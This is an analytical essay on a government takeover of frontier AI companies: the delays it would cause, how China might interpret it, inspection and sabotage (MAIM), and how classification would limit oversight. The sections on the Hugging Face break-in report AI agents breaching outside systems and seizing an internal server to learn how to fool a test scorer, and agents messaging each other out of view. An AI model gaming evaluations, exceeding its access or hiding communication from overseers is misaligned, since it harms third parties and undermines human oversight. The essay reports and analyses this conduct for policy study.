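If officials seize only the leading company and stop its work, the other companies continue. Suppose the leader would have built a system in 12 months and the second company is three months behind. If the second company keeps its pace, it will build the system in 15 months, so the seizure delays the system by three months, however long the leader's work is halted.

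Three months is consistent with Amodei's estimate of the gaps between American frontier companies. But his estimate is one chief executive's judgment, and a company with a strong unreleased model could be further ahead than its rivals know.

Even this delay could shrink if the seized company's chips went to its rivals. If the leader had a quarter of the computing power and cloud companies leased all of it to the remaining developers in proportion to their size, each would have a third more than before. If computing power grows fivefold a year, that equals about two months of growth, so the three-month delay would shrink to one month. The rivals might also hire the leader's researchers. Officials could pay to keep the chips idle, but preventing the hiring would be harder.

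If officials seized only the leading company and kept it running, delays would make it lose its lead. If it were three months ahead, for example, a four-month delay caused by security clearances and resignations would put it behind its private rivals, who would then determine how fast the technology advanced. The officials could continue from behind or stop, but they would also have a new reason to take over the other companies.

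| What the government seizes | If officials stop the work | If officials continue the work |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Not applicable | Private companies set the pace |
| The leading company | A delay of a few months at most, if rivals keep their pace | Little change at first, because private rivals are close behind |
| All domestic frontier companies | A delay of about six to twelve months, or longer if foreign projects are slower | Up to ten months' gain from pooling, minus the delays |

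The figure for stopping all domestic companies is Amodei's estimate of their lead over Chinese models. Many of the best Chinese models are *open-weight*, meaning anyone can download their weights, so his estimate is also a rough guide to how far the best open models trail the closed American ones. If the US government seized a project, it could not recall weights that people had already downloaded.

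A halt could delay progress by more than the length of the American lead if Chinese companies depend on American progress. AI Frontiers reports that OpenAI has suggested the Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by *distillation*, which means training one model to imitate another's outputs. If American companies stopped releasing models, Chinese companies would have no new ones to imitate. Suppose the Chinese projects are behind by nine months of American progress and would move at two thirds of the American pace on their own. They would need more than 31 months to build what the Americans would have built in 12, a delay of more than a year and a half. The delay would be shorter if China responded to the takeover by putting more chips and money into its own projects.

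## How rival states would read a seizure

China's response to a takeover would depend on what officials in Beijing thought it was for. If American agents seized a frontier AI company, foreign governments would soon learn from news reports, satellites and spies that armed guards stood at the gates of its data centers. Few of them would see the agents' orders, and they would have reason to doubt any copy Washington published.

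Most of what officials would do in the first weeks fits either purpose.

| What foreigners could observe | Why a government stopping the work would do it | Why a government racing would do it |
|---|---|---|
| Guards surround the data centers | To prevent anyone from stealing or restarting the models | To keep out foreign spies |
| Foreign researchers lose access | To prevent leaks of dangerous methods | To keep useful methods from rivals |
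| Staff stop talking in public | Investigators have told them not to | The work is now secret |
| The computers keep drawing power | Staff are studying what went wrong, or still serving customers | Staff are training the next model |
| Officials pay researchers to stay | To stop competitors from hiring them | To use their skills |

A government that stopped a dangerous project would be careless to leave its weights unguarded, so an honest halt would include many of the measures that look like preparations for a race.

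### The security dilemma

In a *security dilemma*, what one state does for its own safety makes others less safe and leads them to respond. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that the severity of the dilemma depends on whether other states can tell defensive measures from offensive ones and whether attack or defense has the advantage.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
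|---|---|---|
| **Others cannot tell defense from offense** | The most dangerous case, because even a peaceful state must prepare as an aggressor would | States alarm each other, but all of them can be fairly safe at once |
| **Others can tell defense from offense** | A peaceful state can show that it is peaceful, but aggression may still pay | The safest case |

Military and civilian uses of frontier AI are hard to tell apart, because a model that can repair software can also attack it. After a seizure, foreign officials would also need to tell whether the project had halted or sped up. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about this because they expect a superintelligence project to be separate from the rest of the economy and easy to distinguish from civilian AI, and they say inspections have worked in the past under those conditions.

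Their description fits a purpose-built military project better than a seized company, whose chips may be serving millions of customers. From outside, a data center that answers customers' questions looks much like one that runs automated researchers. If officials also ended the commercial service, power consumption would fall and foreigners could see the difference, but this would cost far more.

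Analysts disagree about how much military advantage a lead in AI would give. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that some expect AI to help attackers, for example by designing new biological weapons or locating the submarines and mobile missile launchers that a nuclear deterrent depends on. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat such methods, and others expect spies to erase any lead.

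Nobody can settle this before the systems exist, but a government's fears would shape its response as much as the facts would. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than aircraft or missiles and that tests of its capabilities are often wrong. If officials in Beijing believed that a lead of a few months could become permanent during an intelligence explosion, they could not safely wait to find out what a seizure was for. Their situation would fall in the top left corner of Jervis's table, whether or not attack had the advantage.

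### What a rival would conclude from silence and from inspection

Suppose that officials in Beijing give a 30 percent chance to "they mean to halt" and a 70 percent chance to "they mean to race". Washington then says nothing. The officials would have expected silence with a probability of 0.8 from a government that meant to halt and 0.9 from one that meant to race. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

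P(halt | silence) = (0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 0.24 / 0.87 ≈ 0.28

The silence has moved them by only two points. Now suppose that Washington instead opens the data centers to foreign inspectors. The officials think a government that meant to halt would do this with probability 0.6, and one that meant to race with probability 0.05. Then

P(halt | inspection) = (0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.05) = 0.18 / 0.215 ≈ 0.84

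The table adds two cases to these. All four start from 30 percent.

| What the rival observes | Probability if they mean to halt | Probability if they mean to race | Resulting belief in a halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 0.8 | 0.9 | 28% |
| All data centers opened to inspectors | 0.6 | 0.05 | 84% |
| One data center of Washington's choosing opened | 0.6 | 0.3 | 46% |
| No inspection, though the rival has asked for one | 0.4 | 0.95 | 15% |

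The probabilities are invented, but the inference depends on the ratio between them. A halting government is twelve times as likely as a racing one to allow full inspection, while both are about equally likely to stay silent. Inspection is informative because it would hurt a racing government, whose training runs the inspectors would find. A rival learns little from seeing guards at a data center, even though guarding is expensive, because the expense arises whatever happens inside. A presidential speech promising a halt is also uninformative, because either kind of government could easily give one.

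The last row suggests that silence becomes more damaging with time. Nobody expects an invitation in the first week, but once Beijing has asked for one, a refusal halves its belief that the project has halted, even though an honest government might refuse.

The officials' next step depends on how sure they need to be of a halt. In the trust dilemma from the earlier section, a rival held back if its confidence was above one half, so 28 percent would lead to a race and 84 percent to restraint. With Katzke and Futerman's payoffs, the threshold was one in nine, so even 28 percent would lead to restraint and silence would do no harm. If a rival valued winning alone above everything else, a convincing halt would show it that it had a chance to do so.

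The starting 30 percent belief in a halt also matters, and Chinese officials would probably base it on what American leaders have said. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that on November 19 Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI. But if escaped American AI systems had also broken into Chinese networks, Beijing would have its own evidence of an emergency. If it started from 50 percent, full inspection would raise its belief in a halt to 92 percent.

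These figures cover only the seized project. If the government seized one of three companies, inspectors could confirm that its computers were off while the United States was still racing through the other two.

### What inspection would expose

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that states often reject arms control because any monitoring close enough to catch cheating would also reveal enough to make them vulnerable. AI data centers fit this pattern. Inspectors would have to learn where the chips are, how many there are and how they are connected. A competitor could use that information to copy the design, and a saboteur could use it to choose targets. If the inspectors also had to check what the chips were running, they might see training methods, which are among the company's most valuable secrets.

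A complete halt would be easier for rival states to verify than a partial one. When the computers are off, inspectors can count the chips, seal the racks and measure the electricity without reading any code. But investigators may need to run the model that misbehaved, and an intelligence agency may want to keep using an older one. Inspectors could not see inside the machines running these models without learning secrets, and from outside they could not rule out that research was continuing there.

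Inspectors also can't search a building they don't know about. Hiding one of the largest training runs would be hard at present because they need so much electricity. But Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware in the long run. If they are right, opening data centers to inspectors will reassure a rival less each year.

Because of these costs, the example gives an honest government only a 0.6 chance of allowing inspection. Many of its security officials would object to it, including some who sincerely wanted the halt.

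### Silence in 1942 and disbelief after 1969

Early in 1942 Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist serving in the air force, looked through the foreign journals in a university library in Voronezh. Two years earlier he had helped discover that uranium atoms sometimes split spontaneously, and he wanted to see how other scientists had responded. He found that the leading American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. In April he wrote to Stalin that the silence pointed to secret work on a bomb, and he urged the Soviet Union to begin its own.

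The evidence that American secrecy led Flerov to this conclusion is strong, because he explained his reasoning in writing. He was right, though partly by luck. American physicists had begun to withhold papers voluntarily in 1940, mainly to avoid helping Germany, when their government was still spending very little on fission. By the time Flerov noticed the silence, the United States had a bomb program.

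It is much less clear that Flerov's letter caused anything. Soviet spies in Britain had been reporting on British bomb research since the autumn of 1941. Stalin's government ordered uranium research to resume in September 1942, and either the spies or the letter could explain the decision. The program stayed small until August 1945. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin put his security chief, Lavrenty Beria, in charge of an all-out effort. The timing makes the link between Hiroshima and that effort far more convincing than the link between the letter and the 1942 decision, and everyone could see that the bomb had been used.

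Flerov learned a lot from silence because physicists normally publish. Frontier AI companies already keep their best methods secret, so a seized company that published nothing would be behaving much as before. This is why silence barely changes what the officials in the example believe. A foreign observer would learn more if a company that used to release a new model every few months released none, but even this would be as consistent with a halt as with a race.

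When the United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, the Soviets did not believe it had really stopped developing them. Ken Alibek, once the deputy head of Biopreparat, the nominally civilian Soviet bioweapons agency, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues assumed the Americans were lying. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning such weapons in 1972, set up Biopreparat soon afterwards, and expanded its program until it employed tens of thousands of people.

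Memoirs by Alibek and others are fairly good evidence that specialists inside the Soviet program disbelieved Nixon, although they had an obvious motive to remember it that way. The evidence that the leaders who approved the expansion disbelieved him is weaker. The expansion also had other possible causes. The program was decades old, and the biologist Yuri Ovchinnikov had been telling the leadership that genetic engineering would make new kinds of weapons possible. He could have persuaded them even if they had believed Nixon.

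American intelligence may have deepened Soviet doubts that the United States had given up biological weapons. The former diplomat Raymond Garthoff wrote in *Polyakov's Run* (2000) that the FBI had used double agents to feed Moscow false reports of a secret American biological weapons program. If he is right, the Soviet government's disbelief in the public renunciation was reasonable. A seizure meant to stop AI could meet the same disbelief if one agency announced a halt while another tried to frighten China with hints of a secret project.

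Nixon turned Fort Detrick, the main research site, over to cancer research and invited foreign scientists, including Soviet ones, to visit. But a visit to one site could not rule out work at another. Alibek toured former American weapons sites with a Soviet delegation in December 1991, and by his account the tour convinced him that the American program had ended, 22 years after the renunciation. He also recalled that officials in Moscow still wanted a report that found an American program, because they had their own program to protect. An AI agency in Beijing whose budget depended on the United States racing to develop AI would have the same reason to report that an American halt was fake.

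### Imitation and espionage

A rival that expected a race could copy the takeover. Chinese officials could merge their own leading projects, pool the chips and classify the work, probably with less resistance from shareholders and courts than American officials would face. Stalin's response to Hiroshima suggests that a sufficiently frightened government can make such a change within weeks. But he was responding to a weapon that had destroyed a city. A seizure would be more ambiguous, and Chinese leaders might first want to know what the American company had built.

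A takeover would make espionage attractive by raising the value of the company's secrets. New security rules would make those secrets harder to steal, so spies would have reason to act before the rules took effect. If the halt was genuine, successful spying might even help, because Beijing would trust its own agent's report that the computers were off more than an American announcement. But the same agent might also steal the model weights, which would let China continue the work that the United States had stopped.

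### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Sabotage is the response with the most elaborate theory, which appears in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote the paper with Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, and Alexandr Wang, who then led the data company Scale AI. It describes *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM, in which a state that tries to dominate the world through AI can expect its rivals to disable the project before it succeeds. The name refers to mutual assured destruction, the condition in which neither nuclear power can attack without being destroyed in return.

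Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang list the ways a state could sabotage a rival's AI project, from least to most severe. Spies would first find out what the project is doing. Hackers could then covertly spoil its training runs, or openly attack the power and cooling of its data centers. As a last resort, the state could bomb the data centers. They think the great powers are already in a position where each would hold back because it expected sabotage if it didn't. They also think states should make this position more stable by agreeing on the steps of escalation and building data centers away from cities.

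Critics doubt that the threat of sabotage would work. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025), argue that nuclear deterrence rests on conditions AI lacks. A missile launch is unmistakable, but no one has defined which AI project is too dangerous to tolerate. A rival may not know how far a project has advanced, and can't be sure that an attack would stop it, since the project may have copies of the weights elsewhere and resume work within weeks. David Abecassis of MIRI, in *Refining MAIM* (2025), adds that a red line drawn at the start of an intelligence explosion leaves very little time to detect a violation. He would draw the line earlier, at something easier to monitor.

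Threats of war over an AI project may also lack credibility. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over what looks like harmless activity. But they do not rule it out, since the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a state might do so again if a rival's AI systems were visibly in an intelligence explosion. Katzke and Futerman see more danger in limited attacks, because a state might be more willing to try a cyberattack or a conventional strike if it believed there would be no nuclear response. In their view, a state can race without a serious risk of war only if its rivals don't understand the stakes, don't know about the project or think they can win.

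A seizure would affect all three conditions. It would show rivals that Washington takes superintelligence seriously, and everyone would hear about it. If the state then pooled several companies' chips, China might also lose hope of catching up. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction for now, which makes preventive war less likely. A takeover after a loss of control would do much to end that complacency. It would make AI look both more dangerous to own and more powerful, which would push a rival in opposite directions.

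A private company is easier to attack than a military site, so a state already considering sabotage would have even more reason to act quickly, before the new guards had settled in. But after the seizure, it would be attacking the American government. If officials had really stopped the project, an attack would give them a reason to restart it.

### Whether China is racing

If Chinese projects were already moving as fast as they could, misreading an American seizure as a move to race would change little. But Rendall and colleagues argue that China does not yet appear to be racing to superintelligence. They see nothing like the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they find that China's government does not obviously talk or act, at least in public, as though it wants to get there first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the claim that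 China is racing comes almost entirely from "US-associated actors", and they note that much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry.

The qualification "in public" matters because a state racing in secret would try to appear not to be racing. Some of the visible evidence would be hard to fake, however. A government that expected a decisive military advantage from AI would probably not let its companies release their best models as open weights, so the Chinese releases are better evidence against a race than official speeches are. They are weaker evidence of what Chinese companies or agencies may be keeping back.

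Rendall and colleagues also doubt that the United States has raced consistently, because it has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports to China. That evidence has weakened since they wrote in October. On November 16, the Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, as Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported, and two Chinese ministries objected.

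If they are right that China is not already racing, the danger in premise 4 is greater, because a seizure that looked like the start of an American race could provoke a Chinese one. They warn that talk of a race could provoke one on its own.

They suggest that states share research on AI safety, partly because it would signal a wish to cooperate. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about devices that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. But they also argue that every state gains when its rivals keep control of their AI. If so, even a racing government would share such research, and a rival could infer little about its intentions from receiving it. Sharing may still be worthwhile because it would make accidents less likely.

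### The US-China dialogue

A government that wanted to explain a seizure to China would need Chinese officials to talk to. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. The 24 Chasa article *Пекин и Вашингтон проведоха среща по въпросите на ИИ в Женева*, citing Chinese state radio, called this the first meeting of an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. China used the meeting partly to complain about American technology restrictions. Later that year, Xi Jinping and President Biden agreed that humans must control the decision to fire nuclear weapons. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports that little else followed until May 2026, when Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to launch an AI dialogue.

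The Chinese and American governments describe different meetings as their first AI dialogue. China's commerce ministry said on September 24 that the first had taken place during that month's trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The American administration described the November round as the first, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported on September 26 that both governments had agreed at the September summit to hold the November round and set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents.

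The planned U.S.-China channel for AI incidents is the part most relevant to a seizure. On November 10, nine days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that it would let each side alert the other to serious incidents. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), neither government has said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites in either country. He added that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, which American law does not yet generally require.

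If the channel had worked before a seizure, Beijing might already know that the company's AI systems had escaped. It would then be more likely to believe from the start that the government was halting the project. A message sent through the channel on the day of the seizure would help less, because a government that was speeding the project up could send the same message.

At Shenzhen, Xi called for China and the United States to guard against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control. Bessent said more specifically that the presidents had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports both versions, and the Chinese one does not mention military decisions. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained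 how anyone would monitor compliance. China promised more cooperation on AI in its summary of the meeting, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough.

According to UDN's Taiwanese report *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the September talks, and the next formal round was due on November 27. By early December neither government seemed to have published any results. Trump and Xi are likely to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

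Proposals for the agenda concern the release of finished systems more than the training of new ones. Bessent wants to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* ("What should the US-China AI dialogue discuss next?", 2026), Gilad Abiri proposes discussing what developers must do before they release a system. Bessent has also mentioned AI agents that nobody can control, a topic closer to the emergency that might lead to a seizure.

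None of this yet includes data center inspections, which did most to change the rival's mind in the example. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship will allow. He points out that China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. Even friendlier governments would need months to negotiate inspection terms, so officials who wanted to use inspections to explain a seizure would have to start negotiating before they had decided to carry it out. The request itself might lead Beijing to ask what they were planning.

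## What classification would hide, and from whom

Once officials controlled an AI company, they would have to decide how much of its work to *classify*, or legally restrict to people who have security clearances and need the information for their jobs. A seizure would remove the main legal obstacle to classifying the work, but it would not classify anything automatically.

### How AI research could become classified

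Most American secrecy is based on a presidential order, currently the White House's *Classified National Security Information* (2009). The order lets an official classify information only if the government owns it, controls it or had someone produce it. The information must also fall into one of eight categories, and the official must be able to describe how its release could damage national security.

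A private company's training methods, however dangerous, normally can't be classified because the government doesn't control them. A defense contract could bring some of them under the classification order, and a takeover would probably bring in nearly all of them. The order's other conditions would be easy to meet, because the categories of information it covers include technological matters relating to national security and the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems.

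The order forbids officials to classify information to hide lawbreaking or administrative error, prevent embarrassment or restrain competition. Officials who seriously doubt that something needs to be secret must leave it unclassified, though nobody can sue them for ignoring this rule. People with security clearances can challenge a classification, and a panel of senior officials hears appeals. If the agency then appeals to the president, the information stays secret during that appeal. Classification usually lasts ten years and can be extended to 25, so an AI project could train several generations of models before the public read about the first.

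A *special access program* restricts information to a smaller group than an ordinary clearance would allow. The president or any of six senior officials, including Clayton as director of national intelligence, can create one. They must first find that the threat to the information is exceptional and that the normal rules are not enough. An official who believed Chinese spies were already inside the lab could easily make that finding. For the most sensitive programs, an agency can deny access to everyone in the National Archives office that oversees classification except its director. The Pentagon must report its special access programs to Congress, but it can restrict the details of some to the chair and senior minority member of each defense committee.

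Under the Atomic Energy Act, by contrast, information about the design of nuclear weapons or the production of their fuel is *restricted data* from the moment it exists, without any official having to classify it, even if a private citizen works it out at home. AI research does not fall under the act, so Congress would have to pass a new law to treat it the same way. But even under current law, an AI system that worked out a new warhead design would probably be producing restricted data on its developer's own computers.

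Nobody knows how far the courts would enforce such a rule against private people. In 1979 a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, though its author had no access to classified documents. The government dropped the case before a higher court could rule, when similar information appeared elsewhere. A version of the act for AI would reach further than a seizure because it would also cover companies the government had not taken over.

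The government has begun some secret evaluation of private AI models without a takeover. Trump's order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told agencies to develop a classified process for testing AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the NSA decides which models count as "covered", and officials share the results with developers "as appropriate". The order creates no licensing requirement, but a model could cross a threshold that the government considers important without the public learning the threshold or the model's score.

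### Who can see into a frontier company now

| Who looks in now | What classification would take away | Closest replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators such as METR | Access for uncleared staff, and freedom to publish | Cleared evaluators who report to officials |
| Government AI safety institutes | Little for cleared Americans, but foreign institutes would need permission | Classified testing |
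| Journalists | Documents and interviews, because staff who talked could go to prison | Official statements and leaks |
| Courts | Much of the evidence in a lawsuit | Judges who read secret evidence in private |
| Investors | Details in company filings | Government auditors |
| Customers | Nothing while the service continues, and everything if it ends | Military and intelligence users |
| Employees who speak out | The right to address the public | Complaints to inspectors general and congressional committees |
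| Legislators | Open hearings, and most members' access | Closed briefings for a few committees |

Customers also belong on this list. Millions of people use frontier models and, without needing authorization, complain publicly when one behaves strangely. Officials who ended the commercial service to free up chips would lose this source of reports.

Investors matter because a company takes a legal risk if it tells them something false. Anthropic would have taken that risk if it had invented the delay in its prospectus. Securities rules already keep classified information out of company filings. If a takeover left the shares in private hands, shareholders could own a company whose main work they were not allowed to read about.

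Courts have often accepted the government's word about what must stay secret. In 1948 an Air Force bomber crashed while testing secret equipment, and the widows of three civilians on board sued. The Air Force refused to hand over its accident report, and in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953) the Supreme Court upheld the refusal without reading it. The report, which became public about half a century later, described poor maintenance and revealed little about the equipment. A family harmed by a state-run AI project could have the same trouble getting the project's accident report.

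### Inspectors general, committees and cleared advisers

*Inspectors general* are officials who investigate their own departments. They can demand documents from a secret program, which METR cannot do at a private company. But the defense secretary can block some of their investigations on national security grounds, as long as he tells Congress. Trump also dismissed about 17 inspectors general in one night in January 2025.

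The intelligence committees of Congress can investigate seriously when they choose to. The Senate committee spent five years studying the CIA's detention and interrogation program and published a long summary in December 2014, almost six years after the program ended. An inquiry into an AI project at that speed would document the project well but come too late to affect it.

Legislators who learn of a problem sooner may be unable to talk about it. Senator Ron Wyden knew in early 2013 that the NSA was collecting Americans' telephone records in bulk. In March he asked the director of national intelligence at an open hearing whether the agency collected data on millions of Americans. The director said no, and Wyden, bound by secrecy rules, did not contradict him in public. The public found out in June from documents Edward Snowden leaked.

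University advisers with security clearances could supply technical knowledge that most legislators lack, but officials choose both the advisers and the questions. In 1945, for example, the government asked four physicists how to use the bomb but not whether to finish it.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes more specific substitutes. Congress would give a board of technical experts the power to approve or reject the training of new models. An internal audit team would examine how managers handled risk, and a separate team would estimate the probability of catastrophe at each checkpoint. For emergencies, the paper suggests copying CRITIC, a government system for urgent intelligence. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time such reports took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

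Her plan would do a lot to inform leaders who wanted to know about danger but, apart from the board, it would do less to restrain leaders who already knew and wanted to continue. Voters would have no way to tell whether the board was doing its job.

### What outsiders learned about the Hugging Face break-in

Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to tell the public about the attack. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, said that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of the company's infrastructure and reached some internal datasets and credentials. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion through its own monitoring and reported it to law enforcement, but did not know whose AI was responsible.

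OpenAI connected the attack to its own models four days later. According to a technical report by OpenAI, a security alert on July 19 led its staff to an evaluation of hacking ability. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files the AI agents had left on an outside service, and they contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack, and its own investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI disclosed its role on July 21. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its police complaint.

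Later that month Hugging Face published a fuller account. Fortune (2026), citing that account, reported that the agents had been looking for answers that would help them pass the test. OpenAI had explained the attack the same way.

OpenAI then let in three outsiders, two from METR and one from Redwood Research. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), the three spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, questioned nine researchers and examined about 1,300 records of what individual agents had done and reasoned. OpenAI first gave them about 285 of these records and supplied most of the rest after they pointed out the gaps.

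The outsiders concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it, and less to steal answers. The motive matters for prevention, because hiding the answers better would not stop agents trying to fool the scorer. OpenAI's own report, published the same day, still described the agents as trying to find or steal solutions, and without the outsiders the public would have had only that account.

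OpenAI set limits on the access it gave Wijk and colleagues. The company could remove any non-public information from their report, and it allowed them to quote only 30 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. It let them state whether the removals mattered, and they found that none had affected their conclusions, except where noted. A shorter post by Greenblatt (2026) lists what the agreement did not cover, including how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked and whether its planned repairs were adequate. Wijk and colleagues took no payment, but they used roughly $400,000 of free computing. They also admit that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of their decisions about the text.

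OpenAI itself disclosed its most embarrassing mistakes. Its monitoring had raised an alarm on June 27, two weeks before the attack. Staff traced the activity to the same kind of evaluation and advised that it didn't need to be stopped. On July 5 they found that agents had taken control of an internal server, and two days later the evaluations resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focused on these missed warnings.

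### The same break-in inside a classified program

Suppose the government had been running OpenAI as a special access program in July 2026 and that its agents had behaved the same way.

| What happened | What would have changed |
|---|---|
| Hugging Face caught the intruder and told the public | Nothing, because secrecy rules would not have bound the victim |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face compared credentials | Officials would have had to clear someone at Hugging Face, find an exception or send an anonymous warning |
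| OpenAI named its own models | An official would have had to declassify the fact, and could have left the attacker unnamed |
| Outsiders read the agents' records and questioned staff | Only cleared people with a need to know could have done so |
| The outsiders published their findings | Officials would have reviewed the text and could have kept all of it secret |
| OpenAI admitted that it had missed warnings | An inspector general might have found the same mistakes and reported them in a classified document |

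Comparing credentials is the most awkward step. The 2009 order lets an agency share secrets with uncleared people in an emergency, but only to meet an imminent threat to life or to defend the homeland. A break-in at a software platform might not qualify. Officials could have told Hugging Face which passwords to change without explaining how they knew. That would have protected the company, but everyone else would have remained unaware of the cause.

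Hugging Face might have traced the attack anyway, since it had found the server's name. A secret program would presumably try to use servers nobody could recognize. If the police had followed the trail to a government data center, prosecutors would have been investigating another part of their own government. In his June order, Trump told the attorney general to prioritize cases in which people use AI to break into computers, but the order was not written with the government's own agents in mind.

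So outsiders would still have learned that an attack had happened, but probably not who was behind it or that there had been two weeks of warnings. Those two facts led people to ask whether the training should continue.

### Radiation experiments and weapons plants

Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working with the American atomic program injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium to find out how the body excretes it. With perhaps one exception, the patients do not seem to have agreed to this. A congressional report described the injections in 1986, but few people noticed until 1993, when the journalist Eileen Welsome identified some of the patients in the *Albuquerque Tribune*.

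President Clinton then appointed the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, which reported in October 1995 that the government had sponsored nearly 4,000 radiation experiments between 1944 and 1974. Most involved small doses that probably harmed nobody, and researchers published much of the work in ordinary journals. But the committee found that officials had kept some experiments secret to avoid embarrassment and lawsuits. In an April 1947 memo, an official of the Atomic Energy Commission ordered secrecy for any document that referred to human experiments and "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits."

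This is strong evidence about motive, because the official wrote it down. The 2009 order now forbids classification for that purpose. But the person who decides whether something is a security risk or an embarrassment often works for the agency that would be embarrassed.

At Hanford, the plant in Washington State that made plutonium, secrecy hid dangers from the neighbors. In December 1949, its operators deliberately released about 8,000 curies of radioactive iodine to test ways of detecting Soviet plutonium production. Normal operations had released nearly 700,000 curies between 1944 and 1947. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island released about 15. The public learned of the 1949 release in 1986, when the Energy Department gave in to local pressure and published 19,000 pages of records. A large federal study later found no link between people's estimated doses and thyroid disease, so the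 harm is uncertain, but secrecy had denied the neighbors any chance to avoid contaminated milk or to object.

Outsiders discovered plutonium contamination around Rocky Flats, a plant near Denver that made plutonium parts for bombs. After a fire there in 1969, the chemist Edward Martell and his colleagues found plutonium in soil samples from outside the fence. The Atomic Energy Commission then acknowledged that most of the plutonium had come from leaking drums of waste. In 1989 the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency raided the plant, and its operator later pleaded guilty to environmental crimes. One part of a government can act against another part's secret work, though in this case it took decades.

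Martell could test the soil for plutonium, and Hugging Face could detect OpenAI's agents, because both the plutonium and the agents had left their original sites. Outsiders have nothing to measure if a new model with dangerous abilities stays on the project's own computers. They might learn of a secret AI project's escapes but have no idea how fast its models were improving.

### Private secrecy and the protection of weights

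AI companies keep secrets too. OpenAI's agents began leaving each other messages on an internal server in May, but the public didn't learn of it until August. A private lab also delayed disclosing the breach of a Medicare portal. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the company's investigation. Companies can currently refuse. In this respect, a state project with a determined inspector general might be better supervised than OpenAI was in June.

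Company secrets leak more than classified ones. An employee who gives them to a reporter risks a lawsuit and a career, while one who gives away classified documents risks prison. A company's managers can also end the secrecy whenever they like. OpenAI could invite METR in within days because its managers thought it was a good idea.

Security officials have a good reason to keep weights and training methods secret, but an incident report need not contain either. OpenAI withheld details of how it had trained the model behind the attack, but the investigators could still explain what the agents had done. Under the 2009 order, officials are to put a small amount of secret material in a separate annex, whenever practicable, so that they can release the rest. Officials would not need to classify the whole account of an accident to protect the weights.

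Dividing a project into compartments may also slow it down, which people who want AI to stop might welcome. The physicist Richard Feynman recalled that a group of young technicians at Los Alamos solved three problems in nine months without knowing what the calculations were for, then nine in three months after Oppenheimer got permission to tell them. Feynman was a gifted storyteller and the technicians were also gaining experience, so the figures exaggerate the effect of secrecy, but it is believable that secrecy slowed the work.

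Feynman also remembered that secrecy had endangered workers at the Oak Ridge uranium plant. They were storing material in ways that could have started a chain reaction, because the rules kept them from knowing what made it dangerous, and he had to go there and explain. In an AI project, the engineers who ran the data centers might similarly not know that the model on their machines had tried to escape the month before.

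### A secret project with systems nobody fully understands

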